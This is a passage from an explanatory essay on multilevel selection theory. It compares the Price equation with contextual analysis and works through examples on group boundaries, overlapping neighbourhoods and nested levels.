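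| Females confined, Price model | 3.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |

The result would affect the estimate of group selection. In this example, the group part is −4 × 0.0625 = −0.25 under the contextual model and −2 × 0.0625 = −0.125 under the Price model. Group selection acts against aggression under both models, but its estimated strength is twice as great under the contextual model.

*Identifying Causes of Social Evolution* suggests that the Price model may be the more plausible one here, and the example's totals support this. With the females confined, the Price model predicts 12 offspring on each patch, while the contextual model predicts 14 on patch A and 10 on patch B. The patches have equal numbers of females, so under the contextual model those on A would have to produce 40% more young just because more of the males are aggressive.

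### When neither model fits

A male's advantage may be partly absolute and partly relative. Suppose that half of it comes from how females respond to him and half from displacing rivals. With females confined, an aggressive male would then leave 3.75 offspring on patch A and 4.25 on patch B. His fitness would still depend on the other males, but only half as strongly as under the Price model. To establish that model, researchers would therefore need to measure the size of this dependence, not just detect it, and check that the effect of the group mean is equal and opposite to that of the male's own trait.

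Both models also assume that individual and group effects add together, so neither fits when the two interact. Earnshaw (2015) doubts that selection can be separated into levels at all in such cases.

The paper doesn't claim that its intervention is feasible in any particular species. Keeping water striders on a patch is possible, but it might change more than the number of females. Females that cannot escape may suffer more harassment, feed less and lay fewer eggs. Aggression would then reduce a patch's output in a second way, and male fitness would depend on the other males even if they did not compete. Confinement also changes the number of females per male, and therefore how hard males have to compete. Researchers could count eggs to detect the loss of fertility, but the change in competition would be harder to correct for.

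The bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* presents a similar problem. It releases molecules that gather iron. Making them harms the individual cell but benefits its whole colony. Adding plenty of iron to the medium would remove the benefit to the colony, but the bacteria make fewer of the molecules when iron is plentiful, so the harm to the cell would change too.

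## Whether there is always one correct division

The water strider experiment is based on the assumption that a male's advantage either depends on his rivals or doesn't, and that the answer determines how much of the selection acts on groups. Realists hold that every case has one correct division of selection between individuals and groups. Elliott Sober took the realist side in a 2011 discussion of Okasha's book. Bourrat assumed realism when comparing methods in 2016, remarking that whether a causal division is possible at all was an important question for another occasion. Conventionalists think the choice between divisions is more like the choice between miles and kilometres.

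Pluralism is harder to classify because the word covers two claims, which Sober and David Sloan Wilson distinguished. The first is that selection acts on genes, individuals and groups in different combinations in different cases. This is a claim about nature, and a realist can accept it. The second is that several descriptions of a single process can be equally good, which makes the choice among them a convention.

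### Two descriptions of the same hunt

Suppose carriers hunt together and share the catch only among themselves, and each hunter gets more when a larger proportion of its group hunts. Let w = 2 + 4xX. In the population of eight, with three hunters in group A and one in group B, the results are as follows:

| | Offspring per hunter | Offspring per non-hunter | Group's total offspring | Hunters' fraction of that total |
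|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 5 | 2 | 17 | 15/17 |
| Group B | 3 | 2 | 9 | 3/9 |

*Individualist and Multi-level Perspectives on Selection in Structured Populations* (Kerr and Godfrey-Smith, 2002) treats the two middle columns and the two right-hand columns as rival ways of describing selection. An individualist assigns fitnesses only to individuals and treats the group as part of their surroundings. A multilevel theorist assigns each group a total output and records how its members divide it.

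Each pair of columns can be calculated from the other. In group A, three hunters with five offspring each and one non-hunter with two have 17 offspring in total, and 15/17 of them are the hunters'. In the other direction, 15/17 of 17 is 15, or five for each of the three hunters. The same steps work for any group size and any fitness rule, so the two descriptions make the same predictions.

Kerr and Godfrey-Smith still think each description makes some facts easier to see. Altruism is an example, because biologists have defined its benefit in two ways. One definition requires a group's total output to rise with its number of altruists, and the other requires every individual to do better when more of its groupmates are altruists. The two can disagree. If w = 3 − 2x + X, everyone gains from living among carriers, but a group's mean fitness is 3 − X, which falls as carriers become more common.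 The first definition is simpler to state in multilevel terms and the second in individualist terms. Earlier pluralists had advised researchers to choose whichever description suited the case, but Kerr and Godfrey-Smith recommend switching between them even within a single case, which they call "gestalt-switching pluralism".

Sober and Wilson agreed that a model with only individual fitnesses could produce the right numbers, but objected that it would not explain them, because only the multilevel description represented the actual causes. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith don't try to refute this, and their equations couldn't. The translation shows that the two pairs of columns contain the same information, but it doesn't determine how much selection acts on groups. From either pair, one can calculate a between-group term of 0.25 with the Price equation or a group part of 0.125 with contextual analysis.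 A realist can accept the translation and still ask which of these is right.

### How many biologists accept equivalence

A similar question arises about kin selection and group selection. Gardner treats them as one process and considers the long dispute between their supporters largely without substance. *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* reports that most biologists consider the two theories formally equivalent, though the number who disagree has grown.

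Martins and Nomura (2026), in *Beyond formal equivalence*, coded 94 studies of models of group or multilevel selection. Of these, 68 discuss whether such models are equivalent to kin selection models.

| Position on equivalence | Studies |
|---|---|
| Mixed, or depends on the case | 39 |
| Mathematically equivalent, but different as explanations | 14 |
| Equivalent, with no such qualification | 12 |
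| Not equivalent | 3 |

Martins did all the coding, so there is no measure of how often a second reader would have agreed. The low number of outright rejections is probably more reliable than the split between the first two rows, which depends heavily on how one reads a paper's conclusions. The search covered two databases up to July 2025 and required a form of the word "model" in the title or keywords. Books, which have been important in this debate, are likely to be underrepresented.

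Judging by the counts, few participants dispute the mathematics outright. Participants disagree instead about when it applies and what follows from it. Martins and Nomura themselves favour a limited pluralism, in which different models can clarify different aspects of a process, but being able to translate one model into another does not guarantee that both describe the same causes.

### One equation, several questions

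Frank argues that contextual analysis is an application of the Price equation, not a rival to it. The simple Price equation doesn't specify what causes fitness, and contextual analysis adds a regression model of those causes. On this view, calling contextual analysis an alternative confuses an abstract identity with one particular use of it.

Frank is right about the algebra, since the derivation of contextual analysis starts from the simple Price equation. However, the dispute is about whether the between-group term in the multilevel version should be called "group selection". Bourrat accepts Frank's point but replies that biologists use the multilevel equation to make causal claims, so it is worth knowing when those claims are false.

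Jeler (2020), in *Explanatory goals and explanatory means in multilevel selection theory*, separates what researchers want to explain from what they use to explain it. They may want to explain why an individual trait spread or why a kind of group did. More than one type of group selection may help explain the spread of an individual trait. Jeler concludes that neither the Price equation partition nor contextual analysis contains its own definition of group selection, so a method's success with some example can't show how we should define the term.

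For instance, suppose that carriers are more fertile and also help everyone in their group, with w = 2 + x + 2X. A group's mean fitness is then 2 + 3X. The between-group term is 3 × 0.0625 = 0.1875, of which contextual analysis assigns 0.125 to the group. The remaining 0.0625 comes from the carriers' own fertility, which would have favoured them even without groups. In Jeler's view, a single process of group selection acts on the proportion of carriers, but only part of it helps explain why the trait spread. Contextual analysis identifies the explanatory part, but doesn't show that the rest isn't group selection.

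Another of Jeler's examples suits the Price equation better. Predators attack sparse groups more often than dense ones, and each attack kills two small animals and one large one. Density therefore determines how many animals a group loses, and body size affects only which ones die. If the dense groups happened to contain more large animals, contextual analysis would wrongly attribute part of their better survival to body size.

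Jeler's position resembles pluralism but leaves less to the researcher's preference. Once the researcher has specified what they want to explain and how the population works, one division usually fits better than the other. This requires knowing about the predators before choosing the method.

### Gardner against Goodnight

Gardner and Goodnight, two prominent users of these methods, argued about them in 2015. Gardner defined group selection as the covariance between a group's average genetic value and its average fitness. Goodnight (2015), in *Multilevel selection theory and evidence*, called the resulting model thoughtfully developed but flawed, and argued that biologists should not use Price's division for multilevel selection at all. Goodnight recommended contextual analysis or the closely related direct fitness method from kin selection theory instead.

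Goodnight's objections included the familiar one that Price's division can indicate group selection on a non-social trait such as eyesight. Gardner replied in *More on the genetical theory of multilevel selection* that this was desirable, because the division is meant to separate the selection that adapts groups from the selection within them that undermines that adaptation. Kin selection theory, with its direct and indirect effects, is the tool for separating social from non-social effects. Gardner considered contextual analysis useful too, but for studying how individuals adapt to life in their groups.

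This reply explains why Gardner wants the between-group term, but a positive value for that term is weak evidence of group adaptation. Gardner himself says that groups will appear designed to maximise their fitness only if something, such as clonality, almost entirely eliminates selection within them. He accepts that good eyesight in clonal groups may be called an adaptation of the individual or of the group, and he agrees with the conventionalist that there is no empirical point in arguing about which.

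Gardner and Goodnight also disagreed about a parasitic wasp that lays one male and one female egg in a caterpillar. Males and females differ for reasons other than the genes under study, so Gardner calculates selection separately for each sex. This splits the pair into two "groups" of one, which makes it unclear whether the pair can be a unit of selection. Goodnight analyzed the pair with contextual analysis instead. Gardner replied that the formula required inverting a matrix that has no inverse, which is equivalent to dividing by zero, and that it was based on the wrong kind of inheritance for wasps. If Gardner is right, Goodnight's analysis fails as it stands. But Gardner's method, although always exact, doesn't provide a between-group term for the whole pair either.

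Goodnight and Gardner also disagreed about cancer. Goodnight saw selection within the body, because cancer cells multiply and pass on their characteristics. Gardner saw none, because the cells' descendants die with the body and contribute nothing to later generations. The answer seems to depend mostly on whether one considers the body's lifetime or later generations. Gardner (2024) took up the argument again in *Multilevel Selection and Cancer*, in response to Okasha.

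Gardner and Goodnight can accept each other's arithmetic, at least in the eyesight case. Gardner wants to explain adaptation, while Goodnight wants to know how groups affect their members' fitness and how populations respond to selection. Martins and Nomura find the same two aims throughout the literature. Of the 94 studies, 27 are mainly concerned with adaptation and 33 with evolutionary change. Most studies of both kinds used a division of selection to explain causes (15 of the 27 and 20 of the 33), not merely as bookkeeping.

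### A benefit that needs both the individual and the group

The hunters are a harder case for realism than any trait whose effects are additive. The covariance of fitness with the trait is 0.625, which raises the hunters' share from 0.5 to 0.69. The Price equation divides the covariance into 0.25 between groups and 0.375 within them. The fitted contextual regression gives individual and group effects of 2 each, which contribute 0.5 and 0.125 to the covariance, respectively.

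Non-hunters leave two offspring in both groups, so they gain nothing from living among more hunters. The regression nevertheless applies the group effect of 2 to everyone, and predicts 2.75 offspring for the non-hunter in A and 1.75 for each non-hunter in B. Adding the product of x and X to the regression makes it fit perfectly. The individual and group effects then both become zero, and the product has a coefficient of 4.

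That doesn't settle how to divide the benefit either. Setting either x or X to zero in 4xX removes the whole benefit. We could therefore credit all of it to the individual or all of it to the group, but not both, since that would count it twice. The individual and group effects of zero in the improved regression also depend on how we measure x and X. If we measure them as deviations from their average of 0.5, the same perfect fit has individual and group effects of 2 again.

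One way to try to isolate individual selection is to imagine that everyone experienced the same group mean, and to attribute the remaining selection to differences between groups. The amount of selection attributed to each level then depends on which mean we choose.

| Group mean experienced by everyone | Hunters' lead in offspring | Individual selection | Remainder, credited to groups |
|---|---|---|---|
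| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.625 |
| 0.25, as in group B | 1 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 0.5, the average | 2 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 0.75, as in group A | 3 | 0.75 | −0.125 |

Contextual analysis gives the figures in the third row, but nothing about hunting makes that row more correct than the others. In the last row, the group part even has a different sign. Under the altruism rule, w = 2 − x + 5X, every row would give the same answer, −0.25 for individuals and 0.3125 for groups.

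A realist could defend part of their position by not counting an individual as part of its own group. A lone hunter in a group of four still has a group mean of 0.25, so it gains one offspring without help. The four hunters gain ten extra offspring in total, and four of these would exist if each hunted alone. It seems fair to credit those four to individuals. The other six, all in group A, require both a hunter and its companions, and the realist still has to explain how to divide them.

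Earnshaw argued in 2015 that some cases have no determinate answer to how much of the total effect was due to group selection and how much to individual selection. The hunters seem to be such a case. This is a problem for the claim that every case has one correct division, but it gives little support to conventionalism in general. It is still a fact that non-hunters gain nothing from the hunt and that hunters gain more in larger parties, so anyone who reported that the group had no effect would be wrong.

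### Whether groups can be causes in their own right

Another objection to realism applies even when effects are additive. The proportion of carriers in a group depends entirely on which members are carriers. Philosophers say that the group's properties supervene on those of its members, meaning that the group cannot differ without some difference in its members. If the members already explain everything that happens, the group may have nothing left to cause. A similar argument in the philosophy of mind holds that if nerve impulses fully explain why someone raised an arm, their intention to raise it is redundant.

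In an early paper, Bourrat concluded that describing selection at two levels is merely a different way of looking at one process. Okasha replied to this kind of argument that selection between groups must depend on something about their members, but need not depend on selection between those members. A group's fitness might depend on its members' traits without depending on how many offspring they have. Bourrat (2024), in *Independence and the Levels of Selection*, rejects this reply using the earlier point that groups of limited size cannot multiply in the long run unless their members do.

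Bourrat therefore gives up the idea that levels of selection could be independent in the strong sense of being separate things in the world. Bourrat accepts that groups consist of their members, and requires only that one can change the strength of selection at one level without changing it at the other. To test this, Bourrat changes one individual's trait but not its number of offspring, or the reverse.

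Suppose two groups of two have trait values of 1 and 2 in the first and 2 and 3 in the second, and each individual's number of offspring equals its trait value. The slope of fitness on the trait is 1 both within and between groups. If the 2 in the second group is changed to 1 but that individual still has two offspring, the slope within its group falls to 0.5, as intended, but the slope between groups rises to 2 because the group's mean trait has fallen. The Price equation therefore fails the test, and so does contextual analysis. If fitness before the same change is instead w = x + X, where x is the individual's trait and X is its group's mean, the individual effect falls from 1 to 0.6 and the group effect rises from 1 to 3.4.

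Changes to several members can offset each other. For example, if two groupmates swap numbers of offspring, selection within the group changes but the group's mean fitness does not. Bourrat accepts this but considers such cases too special, and requires independence when only one individual changes.

The test seems too strict, because changing a trait while holding the number of offspring fixed breaks the rule that connects them. If the individual's trait falls from 2 to 1 and everyone's number of offspring still follows w = x + X, both contextual effects stay at 1.

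Bourrat's own solution divides the trait into the value an individual would have alone and the difference that living in a group makes. For instance, woodlice resist drying out better when they huddle together. Selection on individuals is the covariance between fitness and a woodlouse's resistance when alone, and selection on groups is the covariance between fitness and the extra resistance from huddling. This division passes the test because a woodlouse's resistance when alone can change without changing the extra resistance it gets from huddling.

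However, Bourrat's method cannot detect group effects on fitness that leave the trait itself unchanged. An altruist in the population of eight would be a carrier even if it lived alone, so the group part of its trait is zero. The method would therefore count all selection on altruism as individual selection, even though each individual's fitness depends heavily on its groupmates. Dividing fitness instead of the trait, much as Shelton and Michod do, avoids this problem but fails Bourrat's test, because one individual's extra offspring lower everyone else's relative fitness.

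It may be more useful to ask which parts of the mechanism could change separately. Altruists that share food and altruists that fill a common store can both produce w = 2 − x + 5X. If sharing food reduced an altruist's offspring by 0.5 instead of 1, the individual effect would change from −1 to −0.5 and the group effect would remain 5, but the Price equation's slope between groups would rise from 4 to 4.5. With the common store, a fairer division of the food could halve the altruists' disadvantage within their group without changing the group's output. The slope between groups would stay at 4, while the contextual group effect would fall from 5 to 4.5. Contextual analysis therefore separates the causes in the first case and the Price equation does so in the second, as a realist would expect. The hunters' rule has only one payoff that could change. Raising it from 4 to 5 increases both contextual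 effects to 2.5, the slope between groups to 5 and the average slope within them to 2.5.

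## How the drawing of group boundaries changes the estimate

Group membership was given in every calculation so far. In the field, researchers must decide where one herd or colony ends and the next begins, and the results of both methods depend on that decision.

The table shows three ways to divide the eight individuals into two groups of four. For eyesight, each individual has w = 2 + 2x offspring. For altruism, each has w = 2 − x + 5X offspring, calculated from the original groups, and keeps that number when the boundaries are redrawn.

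| Carriers in the two groups | Eyesight: between | Eyesight: within | Altruism: between | Altruism: within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 3 and 1 (original) | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.25 | −0.1875 |
| 4 and 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0 |

Redrawing the group boundaries never changes the total, but in the eyesight example the share attributed to selection between groups can be anything from none to all. In the altruism example, even the sign of the within-group term changes. A researcher would get the top row by counting just one of group A's carriers as a member of B and one of B's non-carriers as a member of A. Carriers then average 0.25 more offspring than non-carriers in both recorded groups, so a trait that reduces its bearer's offspring by one looks individually favoured. Contextual analysis also gives the wrong result. Because the recorded group means are equal, it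 cannot estimate a group effect, and its individual effect is +0.25 instead of −1.

Physically swapping the two animals would have a different result, because each group would then really have two carriers. Carriers would leave 3.5 offspring and non-carriers 4.5, so the trait would decline.

Eight individuals can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways. With the altruists' fitnesses fixed, the within-group term is positive for 27 of these groupings, zero for one, and negative for the other seven, which include the true grouping.

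### What makes a group real

David Sloan Wilson proposed in 1975 that the relevant group is the trait group, the individuals who affect one another's fitness through a given trait. An animal can therefore belong to different groups for different traits. A bird's alarm call may help everyone within earshot, while its parasites spread only to its nestmates. Trait groups need no visible borders, and Cremer and colleagues note that the mathematics does not require groups to live apart.

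Individuals can also be grouped by shared fate, meaning that they tend to thrive or die together. A third criterion is a physical or social bond, such as the tissue that holds a body's cells together or the ties within a family.

These criteria often give different group boundaries. Animals that compete for a fixed quota of offspring affect each other's fitness, but their fates are opposed, because one gains what another loses. Aphids on the same plant share a fate if the plant dies, even if they don't affect each other's fitness. Bonds are usually the easiest to observe, but they matter for selection only if they affect reproduction.

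In an experiment reported in *Three Perspectives on Multilevel Selection*, Dimond (2014) kept females of the parasitic wasp *Nasonia vitripennis* in vials of five and selected the vials that produced the most adult offspring per fly pupa. Population size did not increase, although the sex ratio changed. Dimond concluded that, depending on how a group is defined, this was either group selection that failed to produce the intended response or not group selection at all. The wasps in each vial shared a food supply and Dimond selected whole vials, but the five stayed together only because the vial confined them.

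The same question arises in computer models. In the local-resource version of the model in *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism*, agents harvest, fight and imitate only among neighbours on a grid, but the Price partition counts all agents with the same colour marker as one group. Colour is a somewhat reasonable basis for grouping, because agents use it to decide whom to attack and whom to share with. However, the model starts with ten clusters and gives each a random colour from a palette of ten. If the draws are independent, the clusters will have only six or seven colours on average, so some distant clusters will count as one group.

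Grouping by colour merges clusters, which moves any selection between them into the individual term. The model's group term favoured restrained harvesting in 96% of time intervals during the first half of the runs. If restrained clusters outlasted greedy ones, grouping by colour would understate group selection for restraint, so the group term would probably still favour restraint if groups were defined by location.

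### Neighbourhoods without boundaries

Some populations are not divided into groups, such as a field of plants in which each plant competes with its neighbors, and they compete with others further along. Godfrey-Smith (2006) argues in *Local Interaction, Multilevel Selection, and Evolutionary Transitions* that multilevel descriptions do not fit such populations, although Wilson had included them as "continuous" trait groups.

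Suppose the eight individuals stand in a circle, with four carriers in a row followed by four non-carriers. Each carrier gives up one offspring and adds two to each of its two immediate neighbours. An individual's fitness is then w = 2 − x + 4N, where x is its own trait value and N is the mean trait of its two neighbours. In order around the circle, the carriers leave 3, 5, 5 and 3 offspring and the non-carriers leave 4, 2, 2 and 4. The covariance of fitness and trait is 0.25.

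We can cut this circle into two groups of four neighbours in four ways. The between-group term is 0.25 for one cut, 0.1875 for two and 0 for the other, and the interactions give no reason to prefer one cut over another. The within-group term is never negative, even though being a carrier directly reduces an individual's fitness.

Godfrey-Smith explains why no way of dividing the circle into groups can be right. The Price partition requires each individual to belong to exactly one group, so interactions can define the groups only if they are transitive, meaning that if A affects B and B affects C, A also affects C. In the circle, an individual affects its neighbour but not its neighbour's neighbour. Counting indirect links would put all eight individuals in one group, with no other group to compete against.

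One can also treat each individual as the centre of its own group. On a square grid where everyone has four neighbours, each individual then belongs to five groups, its own and those of its neighbours. In each of its neighbours' groups, three of the four individuals that affect it are outside the group, so a group's output depends largely on non-members.

The neighbour approach avoids the problem because it allows neighbourhoods to overlap. In the circle, its regression gives an individual effect of −1 and a neighbour effect of 4. The individual part of the covariance is −1 × 0.25 = −0.25. Carriers mostly stand next to carriers, so Cov(N, x) is positive, at 0.125, and the neighbour part is 4 × 0.125 = 0.5.

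Researchers still have to decide how far a neighbourhood extends. If we use the four nearest individuals instead of two, the neighbour effect doubles to 8. The fit is still perfect and the two parts stay the same, so we cannot tell from these eight individuals how far the help reaches.

Godfrey-Smith thinks Okasha would count the neighbour part as group selection. Godfrey-Smith himself would not, because altruism spreads here when carriers tend to live near other carriers, without any competing groups. That seems the better description. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith recommended switching between individualist and multilevel descriptions, but the multilevel one can be used only if the population has at least approximately separate groups. A little overlap does no great harm if researchers assign each borderline individual to one group before using the Price equation.

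### Nominalism about groups

*Cross-Unit Causation and the Identity of Groups* (2022) argues that most theories of group selection require real groups but define them in ways that make their reality impossible to test. It also argues that the alternatives either require or invite nominalism, the view that groups exist as units only because researchers choose to name them.

Defining a group as a set of individuals that affect each other's fitness makes the usual analysis circular. Researchers have to detect those effects before they can draw the group boundaries, but they usually detect them by regressing fitness on the group mean, which requires boundaries.

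Comparing how well different groupings predict fitness helps a little in choosing among them. In the altruism example, a regression of fitness on the individual's trait and the mean trait of its original group predicts every fitness exactly. With the grouping in the top row of the table, the same regression explains about 1% of the variation in fitness. A nominalist can accept this and still regard the better grouping as merely more useful. A good fit also does not show that the members of a group interact, since a boundary between rich and poor ground would fit just as well without any interaction.

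A better approach is to change or remove one individual experimentally and record whose output changes, without deciding on the groups beforehand. If the affected individuals form separate sets, those sets seem to be more than a matter of naming. If the effects overlap, as they do in the circle, any particular division into groups is only a matter of naming, even though the interactions are real.

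### Finding groups automatically

In *Emergent multilevel selection in a simple spatial model*, Hermsen (2022) studied a case where groups are visible but have no exact borders. In the simulation, individuals move slowly, help those close by and compete over a longer distance. They form dense colonies separated by sparsely populated gaps. Altruism declines within each colony, but colonies with little altruism tend to die out while more altruistic ones split in two.

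For a one-dimensional version of the model, Hermsen wrote a program that places borders where population density is lowest. Random fluctuations could make a border appear and vanish repeatedly, and the program would then record false births and deaths of colonies. To prevent this, it adds a border only once density there falls below 20% of the level at which crowding stops reproduction, and removes it only once density rises above 70% of that level.

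With these borders, selection within colonies was negative in 97.6% of time intervals in the second half of the run, and selection among colonies was positive in 98.7%. Hermsen acknowledges that the borders are partly arbitrary but reports that reasonable alternatives make little difference. This is plausible because few individuals live in the gaps where a border might move.

When researchers have records of who interacts with whom, they can instead look for groups in the network, as a study of wild marmots did. Community-detection algorithms find sets of individuals with many ties to each other and few to outsiders. Many of these algorithms have a setting that produces either a few large groups or many small ones, so researchers still have to choose the scale. The ties should represent contact that could affect fitness. If they represented similarity in the trait, the algorithm would put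 carriers with carriers, as in the bottom row of the table, and nearly all selection would appear to be between groups.

### Measuring selection at every scale

Godfrey-Smith knew of no one who had calculated within-group and between-group terms for a population made up purely of neighbourhoods. Doekes and Hermsen (2024), in *Multiscale selection in spatially structured populations*, developed something similar, but without claiming that the neighbourhoods are groups. They draw a disc of radius r around every point in space and split the covariance of fitness and trait into two parts:

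Cov(w, x) = local selection + interlocal selection

Local selection is the average covariance between fitness and trait within the discs, and interlocal selection is the covariance between the discs' mean fitness and mean trait. The derivation is the same as for separate groups, with each disc weighted by its population density. The overlap between discs does not distort the total because every individual falls inside the same number of discs.

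Doekes and Hermsen repeat the calculation for many radii instead of choosing one. In the circle of eight, we can do the same with windows of neighbouring individuals, starting a window at each position.

| Individuals per window | Local selection | Interlocal selection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | −0.0625 | 0.3125 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.094 | 0.156 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0 |

The top and bottom rows follow from the definitions, since a lone individual has nobody to differ from and a window of eight has no other window to differ from. The row for windows of two shows the reproductive disadvantage of altruism, because only the pairs at the two borders contain both types, and in each of them the carrier leaves three offspring and the non-carrier four. Larger windows include more of the benefit carriers get from living together. The row for windows of four is the average over the four ways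 of cutting the circle.

Doekes and Hermsen applied the method to the two-dimensional version of the colony model. Colonies were about 8.4 apart, measured in units of the range of altruism. While altruism was spreading, local selection opposed it up to a radius of about 4, roughly half the distance between colonies, because discs of that size usually contain members of only one colony. But local selection was most negative at a radius of about 0.5. Beyond that, each increase in scale favoured altruism, even while the discs were smaller than a colony. Altruists were therefore clustered within colonies too, which a partition into whole colonies cannot show.

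The other example has no lasting groups. An infection spreads through shifting patches of healthy hosts on a grid, and its strains differ in transmissibility. Local selection favoured the more transmissible strains at every radius. This advantage came only from distances below about five grid sites, and larger distances reduced it, because highly transmissible strains use up the hosts around them. Transmissibility levelled off on the grid, whereas it kept rising in a mixed population.

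The method still has the Price equation's problem with by-products. If the trait in the circle were eyesight, with w = 2 + 2x, interlocal selection for windows of four would be 0.1875, although no individual would affect any other. The method also requires measuring the position, trait and fitness of many individuals, especially when selection is weak. Doekes and Hermsen leave open whether field studies can collect enough data.

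### What a sensitivity check should report

Researchers should state the rule they used to draw boundaries and the interaction that justifies it, and preferably choose both before calculating the terms. They should then repeat the analysis with other defensible rules, such as grouping by location instead of by social ties, and try both group sizes when small groups live inside larger ones. For each version, they should report the two Price terms or the contextual coefficients with their uncertainties, the number and sizes of the groups, and the share of trait variance that is between groups. Without that share, it is hard to tell whether a term changed because the slope of fitness changed or because the groups became more alike.

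The check should also allow for mistakes in membership. Suppose groups A and B were large but kept the same proportions of carriers and the same altruism rule, and a researcher assigned a random 10% of each group's members to the other group. The between-group term would fall from 0.25 to 0.16, and the within-group term would change from −0.1875 to about −0.098. With 25% in the wrong group, the within-group term would be zero, and with more it would be positive. Repeatedly reassigning a realistic share of the members whose group is uncertain would show how much the result depends on where they are placed.

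Shuffling individuals among groups of the same sizes provides a baseline. The between-group term averages 0.009 over all 35 divisions of the eight altruists and non-altruists, and the true grouping gives the highest value, 0.25. This supports the grouping only if the researcher chose it for reasons other than its high value, because a search through all 35 would always find one with the highest value.

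## Three or more nested levels

Groups are often parts of larger units, as troops of monkeys are parts of a regional population. The multilevel Price equation also applies to these nested groups. It divides change into a part between units and a part within them, and if the units contain smaller units, we can divide the second part again in the same way.

### Applying the two-level identity twice

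Suppose every group belongs to one region. Let Y be the mean trait value of a region's members and V their mean fitness, just as X and W are the means for a group.

1. Treating regions as the groups in the two-level identity gives Cov(w, x) = Cov(V, Y) + E[Cov(w, x) within regions].
2. Each region is itself a population divided into groups, so the identity also applies inside it. The covariance of w and x within a region is the covariance of W and X among its groups plus the average covariance within those groups.
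3. Substituting this into the first step gives

Cov(w, x) = Cov(V, Y) + E[Cov(W, X) within regions] + E[Cov(w, x) within groups]

As before, each region and group counts in proportion to its initial number of members.

Frank derives the same expansion using Hamilton's method for two levels, which treats selection within a group as the group's transmission term. The transmission term for regions, the average of VΔY (where ΔY is the change in a region's proportion of carriers), includes selection both between and within a region's groups. Even an individual's copying error may include selection among its genes, as in meiotic drive.

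### Sixteen individuals in two regions

Suppose each region has two groups of four, and fitness follows the altruism rule used earlier, w = 2 − x + 5X.

| | Carriers / non-carriers | Offspring per carrier | Offspring per non-carrier | Total offspring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region 1, first group | 4 / 0 | 6 | – | 24 |
| Region 1, second group | 2 / 2 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 16 |
| Region 2, first group | 2 / 2 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 16 |
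| Region 2, second group | 0 / 4 | – | 2 | 8 |

The regions have mean trait values of 0.75 and 0.25 and mean fitnesses of 5 and 3. Each region differs from the overall means by 0.25 in trait value and 1 in fitness, so the between-region term is 0.25. Within each region, the two groups differ from the regional means by the same amounts, so the term for groups within regions is also 0.25. The covariance within each of the two mixed groups is −0.25, and the two uniform groups contribute nothing, so the within-group term is −0.125. The three terms add up to 0.375. Dividing by the mean fitness of 4 gives a rise of 0.094 in the carriers' share, from 8 of 16 to 38 of 64.

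The carriers' share also rises inside each region, from 0.75 to 0.775 in region 1 and from 0.25 to 0.292 in region 2. Multiplying each rise by the region's mean fitness gives 0.125 in both cases, which is the sum of the two lower terms (0.25 − 0.125). To turn these terms into changes in the carriers' share, we must divide them all by the mean fitness of the whole population. *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* points out, for two levels, that this common scale makes the partition exact.

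### Leaving out a level

In groups that contain both types, each carrier leaves one fewer offspring than each non-carrier. An analyst who recorded regions but not groups would miss this disadvantage and find terms of 0.25 between regions and +0.125 within them. The trait would appear to benefit its carriers, because they average two thirds of an offspring more than non-carriers in the same region.

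If the analyst recorded groups but not regions, the terms would be 0.5 between groups and −0.125 within them. The analyst would get the sign of selection on individuals right but could not tell how much of the difference between groups was regional. In general, omitting a level adds its term to the term for the next level down, which is most misleading when the two terms have opposite signs.

A similar error can affect studies of animals and the microbes they carry. *The Informational Model of the Holobiont* (Carvajal-Rodríguez, 2026) divides evolutionary change into changes in the frequencies of host types, in the frequencies of microbe types, and in which hosts carry which microbes. Carvajal-Rodríguez warns that shared tanks or sites can make hosts and microbes seem to prefer each other. Suppose one tank has 80% type A hosts and 80% type 1 microbes, another of the same size has 20% of each,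 and pairing is random within each tank. If we ignore the tanks, half of all hosts are type A and half of all microbes are type 1, so we would expect 25% of the pairs to combine the two, but 34% do.

### By-products at every higher level

Adding levels does not solve the Price equation's problem with by-products. The table compares eyesight, which helps only its bearer (w = 2 + 2x), with altruism in the population of sixteen.

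| | Between regions | Between groups within regions | Within groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.125 | 0.375 |
| Eyesight | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Half of the change in eyesight appears above the level of the individual, although nobody affects anyone else. If the regions belonged to continents that differed in their proportions of carriers, a by-product would appear between continents too.

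Contextual analysis can remove these by-products if the regression includes a mean for each level:

w = a + c1x + c2X + c3Y + e

The regional effect, c3, is the slope on the regional mean with the individual's trait and its group's mean held fixed. The slope of fitness on the trait is c1 within groups, c1 + c2 between groups in the same region, and c1 + c2 + c3 between regions. By the same steps as for two levels,

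Cov(w, x) = c1Var(x) + c2Var(X) + c3Var(Y)

For eyesight, only c1 differs from zero. For altruism, the effects are −1, 5 and 0, and they contribute −0.25, 0.625 and 0. The regional effect is zero because an altruist helps only its own group. The Price equation's between-region term of 0.25 therefore comes entirely from what happens inside groups.

The regression also gives wrong estimates if it leaves out a level. Without the group mean, it gives an individual effect of +0.67 and a regional effect of 3.33, because the missing group effect distorts both.

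### The growing demand for data

Higher levels have fewer units, so their effects are harder to estimate. Suppose a study covers 80 groups in eight regions. Regional trait means have a standard deviation of 0.25, and unmeasured causes make regional fitness vary with a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error of the slope between regions is then about 0.5/(0.25 × √8), or 0.7. Reducing it to 0.22, the figure given earlier for a two-level study of 80 groups, would take 80 regions, or 800 groups at ten per region.

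The trait must also vary at every level. If all the groups in a region have the same mean, the data cannot separate the group effect from the regional effect, just as they cannot separate individual and group effects when groupmates are identical.

Studying combinations of types requires even more data. With four host types and five microbe types, Carvajal-Rodríguez's test for changes in pairing has 3 × 4 = 12 degrees of freedom (quantities that can vary independently), compared with three for the hosts and four for the microbes. If each host carried three kinds of microbe with five possible states each, there would be 4 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 500 possible combinations, and most samples would contain few examples of any one.

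### Sex ratios, clades and city incomes

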